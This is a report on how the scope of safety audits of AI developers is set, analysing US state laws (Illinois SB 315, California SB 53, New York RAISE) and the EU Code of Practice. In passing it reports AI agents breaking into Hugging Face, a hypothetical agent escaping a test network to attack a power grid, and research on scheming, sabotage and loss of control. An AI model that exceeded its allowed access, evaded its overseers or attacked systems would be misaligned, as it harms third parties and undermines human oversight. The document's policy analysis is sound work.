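# Which misuse risks safety audits of AI developers cover, and how audit mandates set their scope

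## What a safety audit of an AI developer is and how its scope is set

A safety audit of an AI developer is an independent check of the company's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard, by an auditor who sees information the company does not publish. The developers concerned, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their own models before release and now let a growing number of outsiders test them too.

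One purpose of a safety audit is to learn whether people could misuse a model, that is, deliberately use it to cause harm. A model that helps a security engineer find a flaw in a network can help a thief find the same flaw, and outsiders cannot easily tell how well the company guards against such misuse. An audit helps them judge this only if its scope includes misuse. The mandate, which is a law, code, contract or pledge, sets that scope by specifying what the auditor must examine and report.

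### Who checks the developers

Governments do some of the testing through specialist institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links such bodies. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and have since renamed it. They call third-party evaluators crucial to "trusted adoption" of advanced AI. That aim is broader than stopping misuse and could lead testers to focus on other questions.

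Non-profits and companies do much of the rest. The head of the non-profit Fathom estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Two of the non-profits are METR, which studies how capable and controllable models are, and SecureBio, which tests their biological knowledge. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that in February 2025 the institute authorised Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data, to test models on the government's behalf. The planned tests covered mathematics, reasoning and coding rather than misuse, and developers could choose whether to share the results with governments.

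Most of these assessors are engaged through contracts and voluntary pledges. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, NPR reported. Illinois has gone further and enacted a law requiring audits starting in 2028.

### Evaluation and audit

An evaluation tests what a model or system can do, tends to do or refuses to do, usually by giving it questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. An audit is broader. The auditor compares what a company claims and does with a standard, and so needs internal documents and conversations with staff as well as access to the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that an audit includes both verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as how much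 computing power a training run used. They use "evaluation" in a wider sense than the one above, to cover the organisation as well as its models.

By that definition, there were hardly any audits at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, concentrated on models, and seldom looked at safeguards, platform-level controls or safety culture. METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk was among the first checks that they would count as audits, even at the lowest level of rigour. That review had little to do with misuse, because sabotage by a model is a danger that comes from the system itself.

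People also use the word "audit" for much less than this. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an early statement of purpose from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, uses the term for tests of a system and for reviews of training design, deployment, security and governance. On that usage, two weeks of testing a single model counts as an audit, and many checks called audits are of this kind. The narrower sense is more useful for judging scope, because testing a model does not show whether the company's staff follow their own rules when they decide to release it.

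Audits also differ in how much confidence they can support. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels:

- At the lowest level an auditor spends somewhere between a few weeks and a few months on one system, and takes much of what the company reports on trust. The authors put the cost, very loosely, at $300,000 to $600,000.
- The second level takes months and perhaps $1 million or more. The auditor reads internal decision records, interviews staff across the company and reruns a sample of the company's own tests.
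- The third involves an engagement of several years with full access to all models, and the fourth adds continuous verification strong enough to catch deliberate deception. Neither was feasible when the authors wrote.

A higher level on this scale normally also means a wider scope, because the auditor sees more of the company. But an audit can reach high confidence with a narrow scope. For example, an auditor could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a model cannot help anyone make nerve agents, yet never check whether it can help someone commit fraud.

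### Misuse and the risks next to it

Brundage and colleagues sort the risks that an audit might cover into four groups. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, as when a criminal has it write the software for an attack on a hospital's computers. Unintended behaviour is harmful action by the system that neither its developer nor its user wanted, as when an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) is told to tidy a folder and permanently deletes critical files. An information security failure occurs when, for example, an intruder copies a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. The last group is harm from ordinary use, such as a lonely person's emotional dependence on a chatbot.

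To check the list, the authors reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The four groups covered every incident except those that did not involve the most capable general-purpose systems and those in which the harm was not very significant. This supports the categories reasonably well, though the result depends partly on the authors' own judgement of which harms were significant.

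The authors treat misuse as a broad category that includes cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale disinformation, violent crime, fraud, and sexual images of children or of people who did not consent. An auditor who examines only cyberattacks and weapons can truthfully claim to have examined misuse, even though they have not examined most of these risks.

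The groups sometimes overlap. A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so a security failure can quickly lead to misuse. Hacking can be either misuse or unintended behaviour. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was unintended behaviour, but it would have been misuse if a criminal had directed the agents. A test of a model's hacking skill is relevant to both cases. A test of whether the model refuses to help criminals is relevant only to misuse, and a test of whether it deceives its developers is relevant mainly to unintended behaviour.

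### Six choices that fix the scope

Six choices determine what an audit covers: the list of risks, the object examined, the standard applied, the configuration and access the auditor is given, who chooses and pays the auditor, and what may be published. A legislature can make some of these choices. Where no law applies, the developer and the auditor negotiate them.

Even a skilled auditor won't plan work on a risk that is missing from the audit's list. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that its July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol looked at strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own goals). None of these concerns what a person might do with the model. In November 2026, OpenAI announced four agreements that give outside assessors deep access to its internal systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*,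 these also deal mainly with whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring would catch them if they did not. This emphasis makes sense after the Hugging Face break-in, but it leaves most questions about misuse for others to examine.

An auditor can examine a model, a product built on it, or the whole company. Developers keep many versions at once, including research models, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can therefore be right to clear the best-known version but miss a more dangerous one. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning a finding that is true of the part but misleading about the whole. METR designed the assessment behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) as "entity-based rather than model-specific" to avoid tying its work to single releases.

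A safety audit measures a developer against a standard, which may be a law, industry practice or the developer's own safety framework, the document that lists the severe risks it tracks and how it will respond to them. An auditor who holds a company to its own framework can report that the company broke its rules, but has no basis for reporting that the rules leave out a risk. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists confirming a developer's evaluations or claims among the purposes of outside assessment, and an assessment with that purpose starts from claims the developer has chosen to make.

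An audit's scope depends partly on which configuration of the model evaluators test and what access they get. Testing a model with its refusals and filters removed shows what it could do for a determined attacker, while testing it as customers use it shows whether the protections hold. Testers in cybersecurity and biosecurity did both for GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Access also includes time. NPR reported that SecureBio narrowed its assessment of OpenAI's Astra model when OpenAI agreed to five business days, and that it ultimately got four. Results also become outdated, since a new tool or a looser filter can change what a misuser can do. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* makes the general point that a system that passed last month may behave differently today.

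OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and states that no payment depends on the results. But the developer still picks the assessor and can shape the questions, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms". Abdu and Jacobs (2026) see a similar tension across the field, where the parties that make and sell AI also play a key role in designing its evaluations.

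According to contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, assessors must get the company's written approval before they publish, and the outputs of unreleased models are confidential. OpenAI says the review is for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and there is a real case for withholding details that would help someone build a weapon. But if a published report doesn't mention a particular misuse risk, readers can't tell whether nobody tested for it or the result was kept private.

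### A correct answer to a narrow question

Suppose a developer sells a chat model and a telephone agent, built on the same model, that can imitate voices. It hires an auditor to find out whether the chat model gives an untrained person more help in making a biological weapon than textbooks and a search engine would. Biologists test the chat model for six weeks with its safeguards off, and the auditor correctly reports that it gives no such help. During that time, a fraud ring uses the telephone agent, which the audit does not cover, to call thousands of pensioners in the voices of their grandchildren.

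Fraud was not on the audit's list of risks, and the auditors did not examine the telephone agent, so nobody in this case has lied or been careless. A problem arises when the company advertises that it has "passed an independent safety audit" and customers assume the audit covered everything it sells.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* offers three questions for spotting claims that go beyond their evidence: what exactly someone claims about a system, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. The six weeks of testing support a claim about one model and one kind of weapon, but not a claim that the company has misuse under control.

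A defender of a narrow mandate could argue that nobody can audit everything, and that qualified biologists have limited time and should spend it on the risks that could kill the most people. That is a good argument for limiting an audit's scope, but it doesn't entitle the company to advertise the result as a verdict on its safety in general. A narrow audit can also miss harms to other people, and Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly built system of assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people.

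### Evidence about scope

Laws and codes set out what an auditor must examine, but they do not show whether anyone has done it well. Published evaluations are evidence of what testers examined in a given model at a given time. This record is incomplete because developers' reports on new models often omit the methods and sometimes the testers' names.

The type of test matters as much as the topic. A capability test checks whether a model could help with a harmful task, while a safeguard test checks whether the protections stop someone who tries to use it for one. Commercial assurance covers what business customers want to know, chiefly reliability, security and the protection of their data, so a product can be certified and still be useful to criminals.

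Counting which risks appear across many evaluations can reveal neglect that no single report would show, but the totals depend on how researchers sort the risks and on what developers have made public. Field experiments on auditors are the best evidence on cause and effect, because researchers can change how auditors get work and how they are paid, then see whether their findings change. How far such a result applies to another industry is a matter of judgement. Case reports from 2026 give the terms on which assessors worked, including the number of days they had. There are few such reports, and most come from organisations that hope the developer will invite them back.

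## What US state laws tell auditors to examine

Illinois is the first US state to require safety audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. California and New York already had laws on the largest developers, but Illinois also requires developers to hire an outside party every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

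The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" mostly determines what an auditor must examine, because nearly all the safety duties that the auditor checks concern catastrophic risk.

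### The definition of catastrophic risk

In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's own development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. A fall in the value of shares does not count.
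- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident the model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (the weapons clause). Or it acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it (the crime clause). Or it evades the control of its developer or user (the control clause).

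The legislature then excluded three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

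The definition concerns risks, so a developer has to plan for harm on this scale before any has happened. Small daily harms do not count as a catastrophic risk, even if their total is large.

Only the weapons clause covers the usual pattern of misuse, in which the model helps a person cause serious harm. The crime and control clauses cover a model acting with effectively nobody in charge. The definition therefore treats a poisoner and a hacker quite differently, even if both rely on the same model and do equal damage.

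### Five cases

The following cases are one reading of how the definition applies to particular events. No court has tested this reading. The Act does not take effect until January 2027, and the legislature did not define "expert-level", "meaningful", "serious injury", "cyberattack" or "single incident".

**A novice makes a pathogen.** Suppose a man with no laboratory training uses a model to grow and release a dangerous virus, and the model corrects his mistakes as a virologist would. The weapons clause covers this if the release could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It applies even though he is in charge throughout, because it has no condition about human oversight.

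The likely dispute is over whether information was already public in "substantially similar form". The exclusion applies if the model only repeats a textbook. It applies less clearly to advice on why a particular novice's cell culture keeps dying, which is much harder to find in a library. A lawyer could argue either way about a model that gathers facts from forty obscure papers and organizes them into a usable procedure, because each fact is public but the novice may do far better with the model than without it.

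Suppose a gang uses a model to break into hospital networks, lock the records and demand payment, causing $2 billion in damage. Its members choose the targets, read the model's reports and tell it what to do next. This is both a cyberattack and extortion, and the damage is twice the threshold. But because the gang supervises the model, the crime clause, read literally, does not apply, and the risk is outside the definition.

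The legislature did not specify whose oversight counts, so one could argue instead that oversight is "meaningful" only when the person exercising it is trying to prevent harm. That seems strained, because the control clause names the "developer or user", which suggests that the drafters singled out particular people when they wanted to. A better argument is that a criminal who types one instruction and returns two days later has supervised very little. More attacks will fit that description as agents come to work for longer on their own. The control clause probably does not support the opposite reading, because if the gang tricks the model into ignoring its safety training, the gang, not the model, has evaded the developer's control, and the model is still doing what its user wants.

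**An agent attacks alone.** During a security exercise, an agent might leave its test network and shut down the control system of a regional power grid, with nobody instructing or watching it. If harm above the threshold was foreseeable, the crime clause covers this, and the control clause very probably does too. The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 involved similar conduct, but whether it revealed a catastrophic risk depends on how much damage such agents could foreseeably have done. The power grid attack is unintended behaviour. It would be misuse if a criminal had released the agent with a general instruction to extort money and left it to pick the victims. The definition therefore covers a criminal who leaves an agent to hack unsupervised, but probably not one who supervises it.

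**A fraud ring uses a voice agent to call pensioners in the voices of their grandchildren.** It takes $6,000 from each of 200,000 people, or $1.2 billion in all. Theft by false pretense is on the list of crimes and the total is over the threshold, but the harm has to arise from a single incident, and each call is a separate theft. A lawyer might argue that the whole campaign is one incident. Even then, the harm would count only if the ring had left the agent without meaningful supervision.

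**A federal agency uses a model lawfully.** An agency runs a cyber operation abroad in which a model chooses and carries out each step without human approval, destroying property worth more than $1 billion. The conduct fits the crime clause, but the exclusion for lawful federal activity applies. That exclusion does not cover a state police force, a foreign government or a federal official who breaks the law. An auditor relying on it would have to judge whether the operation was lawful, which is an unusual question for an AI safety specialist.

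### What the auditor judges

The audit covers only section 10 of the Act, which contains the developer's main safety duties. It does not cover the duty to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours (section 15) or the protections for whistleblowers (section 20).

Section 10 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the Act calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the protections that follow, the use of third parties to assess both, and the security of unreleased model weights. The company must also publish a report with every new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.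 It must regularly send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor would therefore have grounds to examine a claim that a model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, but normally not a claim that it cannot help anyone commit fraud, even if that claim were false.

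The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10
- any material deviations, the explanation for them, and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has named senior people to carry out its duties and given them enough authority
- the names of those who took part in the audit, their conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing these
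- the methods of the audit and the nature of the information that the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The developer then publishes a redacted copy.

An auditor could complete every item on this list by reading documents, interviewing staff and comparing the company's decisions with its written rules. None of the items is a test of a model. The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work but doesn't mention access to models. An auditor who wanted to run tests could argue that the model is a necessary material, and could cite the requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". But there have been so few audits of AI developers that auditors have little settled practice to cite. The Act also doesn't set a level of confidence that an audit must reach. Brundage and colleagues propose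 four such levels, the second of which includes rerunning a sample of the company's own tests.

Other parts of section 10 touch on outside testing of models, but they require only that the framework describe how the company approaches the use of third parties and that the report on a new model state the extent of their involvement. A company that truthfully wrote "none" would seem to have met the reporting duty. A clean audit would then be good evidence that the company has rules on catastrophic risk and largely follows them, but the evidence on whether its model can help someone build a weapon would still come from the company itself.

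### How the developer's framework sets the scope

The Act sets the outer limits of catastrophic risk and leaves decisions within those limits to the developer. The most important is where to put the thresholds.

Suppose two companies have equally capable models, which can help a biology graduate make a dangerous virus but can't guide a complete beginner through the work. The first company's framework requires extra safeguards once a model can help a graduate, and the second company's only once it can guide a beginner. The first company must add safeguards before release and the second does not have to, yet an auditor could find that each followed its own rules. The auditor could object to the second threshold only by arguing that it does not meet the statutory requirement to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. That is much harder to establish than a missed deadline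 or a skipped test.

Developers also change which risks they track. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and left it to other policies. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. An auditor who checked each company against its own framework that autumn would have had reason to ask about manipulation at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI, although people could misuse either company's models to manipulate others.

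It is unclear whether an Illinois auditor could ask about a mass manipulation campaign run by people, even at Google DeepMind. The Act defines a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, and such a campaign does not obviously fit any of the three clauses. The company could argue that its rules on manipulation are voluntary additions that fall outside the audit. The auditor could reply that the Act requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, which includes these rules. The same dispute could arise over the ransomware gang. If the auditor is right and a company's framework covers hacking directed by people, the audit would cover it too, even though the statutory definition leaves it out.

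The penalties give companies some reason to include fewer risk categories in their frameworks, because each one adds a commitment they could be fined for breaking. Under the Illinois General Assembly's scheme, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The incentive is probably weak, since $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered, and a company may gain more from customers by appearing thorough.

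A developer can also revise its framework during the year, but it must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. The auditor can check that the justification appeared on time, but the Act contains no test for whether the justification is good.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Illinois took most of this design from other states. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Act's definitions and thresholds as closely tracking those of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the casualty and damage thresholds, the three clauses and the exclusions are the same almost word for word, so all five cases have the same result under California law. California also requires developers to write, publish and follow a framework, but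 it does not require an audit, so no outsider has a duty to check whether they follow it.

One of the legislature's opening findings in SB 53 does not fit well with the definition. It describes catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives AI-enabled hacking as an example. Hacking with the help of AI is a malicious use, yet the crime clause excludes any attack that people meaningfully supervise. A lawyer could cite the finding to support a broader reading of "meaningful human oversight". That argument would be weaker in Illinois, where the legislature enacted the definition without any findings.

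Compulsory audits were proposed before SB 315. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a more demanding bill, would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor every year from January 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, written in 2025 while the RAISE Act was waiting for a signature, expected a lobbying campaign against the New York bill similar to the one against SB 1047. The New York bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that they judged to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

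Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after agreeing with legislators to amend it. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which take effect in January 2027, replaced much of the text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). They widened the definition in one respect, by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to just over 50.

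An earlier version of the New York bill required audits, but the final law does not. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has sections on transparency, reporting, violations and rulemaking but none on audits, and the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), finds nothing like the Illinois audit in California or New York. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. The office could use that power to spell out existing duties, but it probably could not create a duty to be audited, because its rules are meant to implement the provisions the legislature passed.

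### What SB 813 and AB 1405 add

In September 2026 California enacted two laws about the people who audit AI. Neither obliges a developer to hire them.

SB 813 creates a status for expert assessors called independent verification organizations. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide how to select them and when to suspend them. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't specify any risks that an organization must assess. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency considers whether the applicants have the expertise to judge an AI system's risks. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so these groups may reach some agreement on what to measure.

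An early draft of the law did list specific high-impact risks. As summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the draft required applicants to explain how they would mitigate cybersecurity risks, the four kinds of weapon in the weapons clause, "malign persuasion", and models that act on their own or escape. If an organization had certified a model, a court hearing a claim for injury or damage would also have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant proved otherwise. The final law contains neither the list nor the presumption, and an audit is now relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case.

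A later draft of SB 813 would still have let auditors assess developers against an "advanced safety standard" more demanding than the law, as well as audit their compliance, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law defines a "covered AI audit" as an audit of only the controls, processes or systems that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, fairly describes SB 813 as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments of safety risks, but the law explicitly leaves developers free not to engage the organizations that carry them out.

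AB 1405 regulates auditors through a public registry, which opens by January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. The bill defines such an audit as SB 813 does, so the scope depends on which California law the auditor is checking compliance with. An audit under SB 53 would cover catastrophic risk, while an audit under another state AI law could cover different harms. A test that a developer commissions voluntarily, such as a trial of how well a model resists fraudsters, would probably not be a covered AI audit, so the tester would not need to register.

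The most useful part of AB 1405 for judging scope is its list of what a report must contain. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must state the audit's scope and objectives, the results and the evidence for them, and whether the company followed the internal safety standards within that scope. The auditor must also describe the audit's limitations, including any matters within scope that were not assessed and any material gaps in evidence or access. For example, if an auditor agrees to examine a company's protections against biological weapons but runs out of time before looking at the filters on one product, the report must disclose the omission. An Illinois report must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed. A careful reader might work out from this what is missing, but the Act does not expressly require a list of gaps.

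AB 1405's rule applies only to gaps within the agreed scope, so an auditor hired to look only at weapons need not mention fraud. The auditor gives the report to the company, and the law does not require the company to publish it. Licensed accountants can meet the reporting requirements by following their profession's standards, if the report addresses the same subjects.

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, regards the two statutes as a first step towards compulsory audits, and told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If California makes audits compulsory, it will already have registered auditors and designated experts, but it will still have to decide which risks they examine.

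### Should the definition be so narrow?

A narrow definition has advantages for both auditors and companies. An auditor can reach a finding only on a reasonably clear duty, and "prevent misuse" is too vague. A general-purpose model can assist with almost any crime that involves reading, writing or planning, so a law on all misuse would oblige the auditor to examine protections against everything from forged references to stalking. The report would probably be long and cover each risk only briefly. Hochul's complaint about specificity was partly that companies could not be sure of meeting their duties. California's legislators called for "targeted interventions" and wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

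The narrow definition can also be defended on political grounds, because a bill that held developers responsible for every fraud committed with their products would surely have been harder to pass. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. It is unclear from the votes how much the narrow definition helped, because two other states had already enacted much the same rules.

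The definition is harder to check than this defence suggests. An auditor can apply a numerical threshold of 50 and can tell whether a company published a document on time. But deciding whether help is "expert-level" or supervision is "meaningful" takes judgement, and whether a $2 billion ransomware attack is covered depends on those terms.

The main objection is that most misuse falls outside SB 315's scope. Making sexual images of a classmate causes serious harm, but the harm is far below the Act's threshold and the conduct is not on its list. The same is true of most fraud and of disinformation campaigns that people direct. Defenders can answer that other laws deal with these harms, and the Illinois legislature left existing duties in place. But those laws mostly punish the person who commits the crime, and SB 315 gives auditors no reason to check whether the developer made it easy. Cities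 cannot pass their own rules to require that check, because the Act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

Limiting audits to the gravest harms is reasonable, and the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion already do this. The condition about human oversight is harder to justify, because it excludes attacks well over the thresholds if a criminal was overseeing them. The weapons clause covers a person who grows a virus with a model's help, even though that person is also to blame and the developer also only made a tool, so the criminal's blame is a weak reason to exclude cyberattacks. If legislators want auditors to examine the worst misuse of AI, they could drop the oversight condition for cyberattacks and keep the thresholds. For misuse that would still fall outside the audit, they could require each report to name the main risks the auditor did not examine. Neither SB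 315 nor AB 1405 requires this, though it would add very little to the cost of an audit.

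## What European rules and government testing arrangements cover

European rules cover the ransomware gang, which probably falls outside the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk. The European Union regulates the largest AI models through its AI Act, and in July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice that developers can follow to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it meets its duties under the Act.

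The Code's Safety and Security chapter deals with severe risks from general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. When the chapter appeared, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

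### The four risks on the EU's list

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. In close paraphrase, they are:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: risks from enabling attacks or accidents, including by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.
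- Loss of control: risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: risks from enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. The wording about barriers to entry and increased impact appears here too.
- Harmful manipulation: risks from enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

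Three of the four risks are largely misuse, and the exception is loss of control, which is unintended behaviour. The drafters treated a malicious person using a helpful model as the normal case. The cyber entry applies whether or not anyone supervises the model, and no entry sets a minimum death toll or dollar loss.

The phrase about barriers and impact describes two kinds of uplift. A model lowers barriers when it helps a novice do what previously only experts could do, and it increases impact when it helps an expert cause more harm. An evaluator who recruits only novices for a biology trial therefore tests only one of the two kinds of uplift the Code covers.

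Harmful manipulation is not a category in any of the three state laws. The chapter's entry on it would cover a foreign government that used a model to pose as thousands of voters before an election, but not a scammer who persuades one widow to hand over her savings. A fraud ring that calls 200,000 pensioners in their grandchildren's voices is a harder case. It fits the entry's wording because it deceives a large population through personalised targeting. But the chapter describes the danger in terms of democratic processes and fundamental rights, which suggests that the drafters had political influence in mind rather than theft.

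### How developers must look for other risks

In addition to the four risks, a signatory must draw up its own list of risks that the model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must consider what it knows about the model, what has gone wrong with similar models, and any relevant information from the Commission's AI Office. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. It must treat those the same way as the four, which includes evaluating the model and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

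The chapter lists examples of risks that might turn up in this search, including risks to privacy and public mental health, and risks from illegal content such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Fraud is not listed, but it plainly belongs under public security or society as a whole.

Whether such a risk passes the last step depends on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. A developer could argue that sexual images of classmates aren't a risk specific to advanced models, even though they spread at scale and do obvious harm, because small image generators that anyone can download also produce them. It could say the same about cloned voices. The argument is weaker for a model that can hold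 a convincing half-hour conversation with each pensioner, since older systems could not.

The developer is the first to decide which risks to test. An open-ended search is better than a closed list at catching risks that nobody foresaw when the Code was written, but it also lets a company justify leaving out risks it would rather not test. Readers of its safety report would need to see the risks it rejected as well as those it kept.

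### When outsiders must do the testing

The AI Act allows either internal or external testing, but the Code requires signatories to have independent evaluators test each model for the systemic risks it poses, in addition to the company's own tests. Evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned and experience of testing models, and they must keep what they learn secure. The developer must give them enough access, information and time.

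The first of two exceptions applies when the model is similarly safe or safer, for the risk in question, compared with an earlier model whose risk the developer has found acceptable. The developer needs evidence for this, such as benchmark scores no higher than the earlier model's. The exception applies to each risk separately, so a new model that is better at hacking but no better at biology might get outside tests for hacking and none for biology.

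A developer can also do without outside evaluators if it looked for qualified ones early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is sensible for a field of a few dozen organisations, but it probably won't affect all risks equally. Many more firms test for hacking skill than for mass manipulation, and a company can more easily report truthfully that nobody was available when a risk has received less attention.

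Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office a report on the systemic risks it identified, its analysis of them and its mitigations, as the law firm BCLP explains. The report includes any available findings from the outside evaluators, or a justification if the signatory used no such evaluators. The signatory must publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

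All this is evaluation rather than audit, because the outsiders test the model and the Code does not require them to check whether staff followed the company's own rules. An auditor in Illinois must check that but need not test the model. A company that operates in both places will have two independent reports by 2028, and a customer who reads only one could easily think it also covers what the other does.

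### The Commission's own power to test

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, and if these do not show whether the developer complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at Union level, particularly after a warning from the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

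The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work, and may ask for access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

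These powers cover any systemic risk, so the Commission could investigate fraud even if the developer had removed it from its own list. But the powers are discretionary, so developers do not face a Commission evaluation every year, whereas they would face an Illinois audit annually. The powers are also too new for anyone to know which risks the Commission will choose to test.

### A secret hacking test decides which models Washington reviews

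The US federal government relies on voluntary review. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 and gave agencies 60 days to set up the review. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires a classified benchmark, or standard test, of "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The benchmark determines the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this power went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

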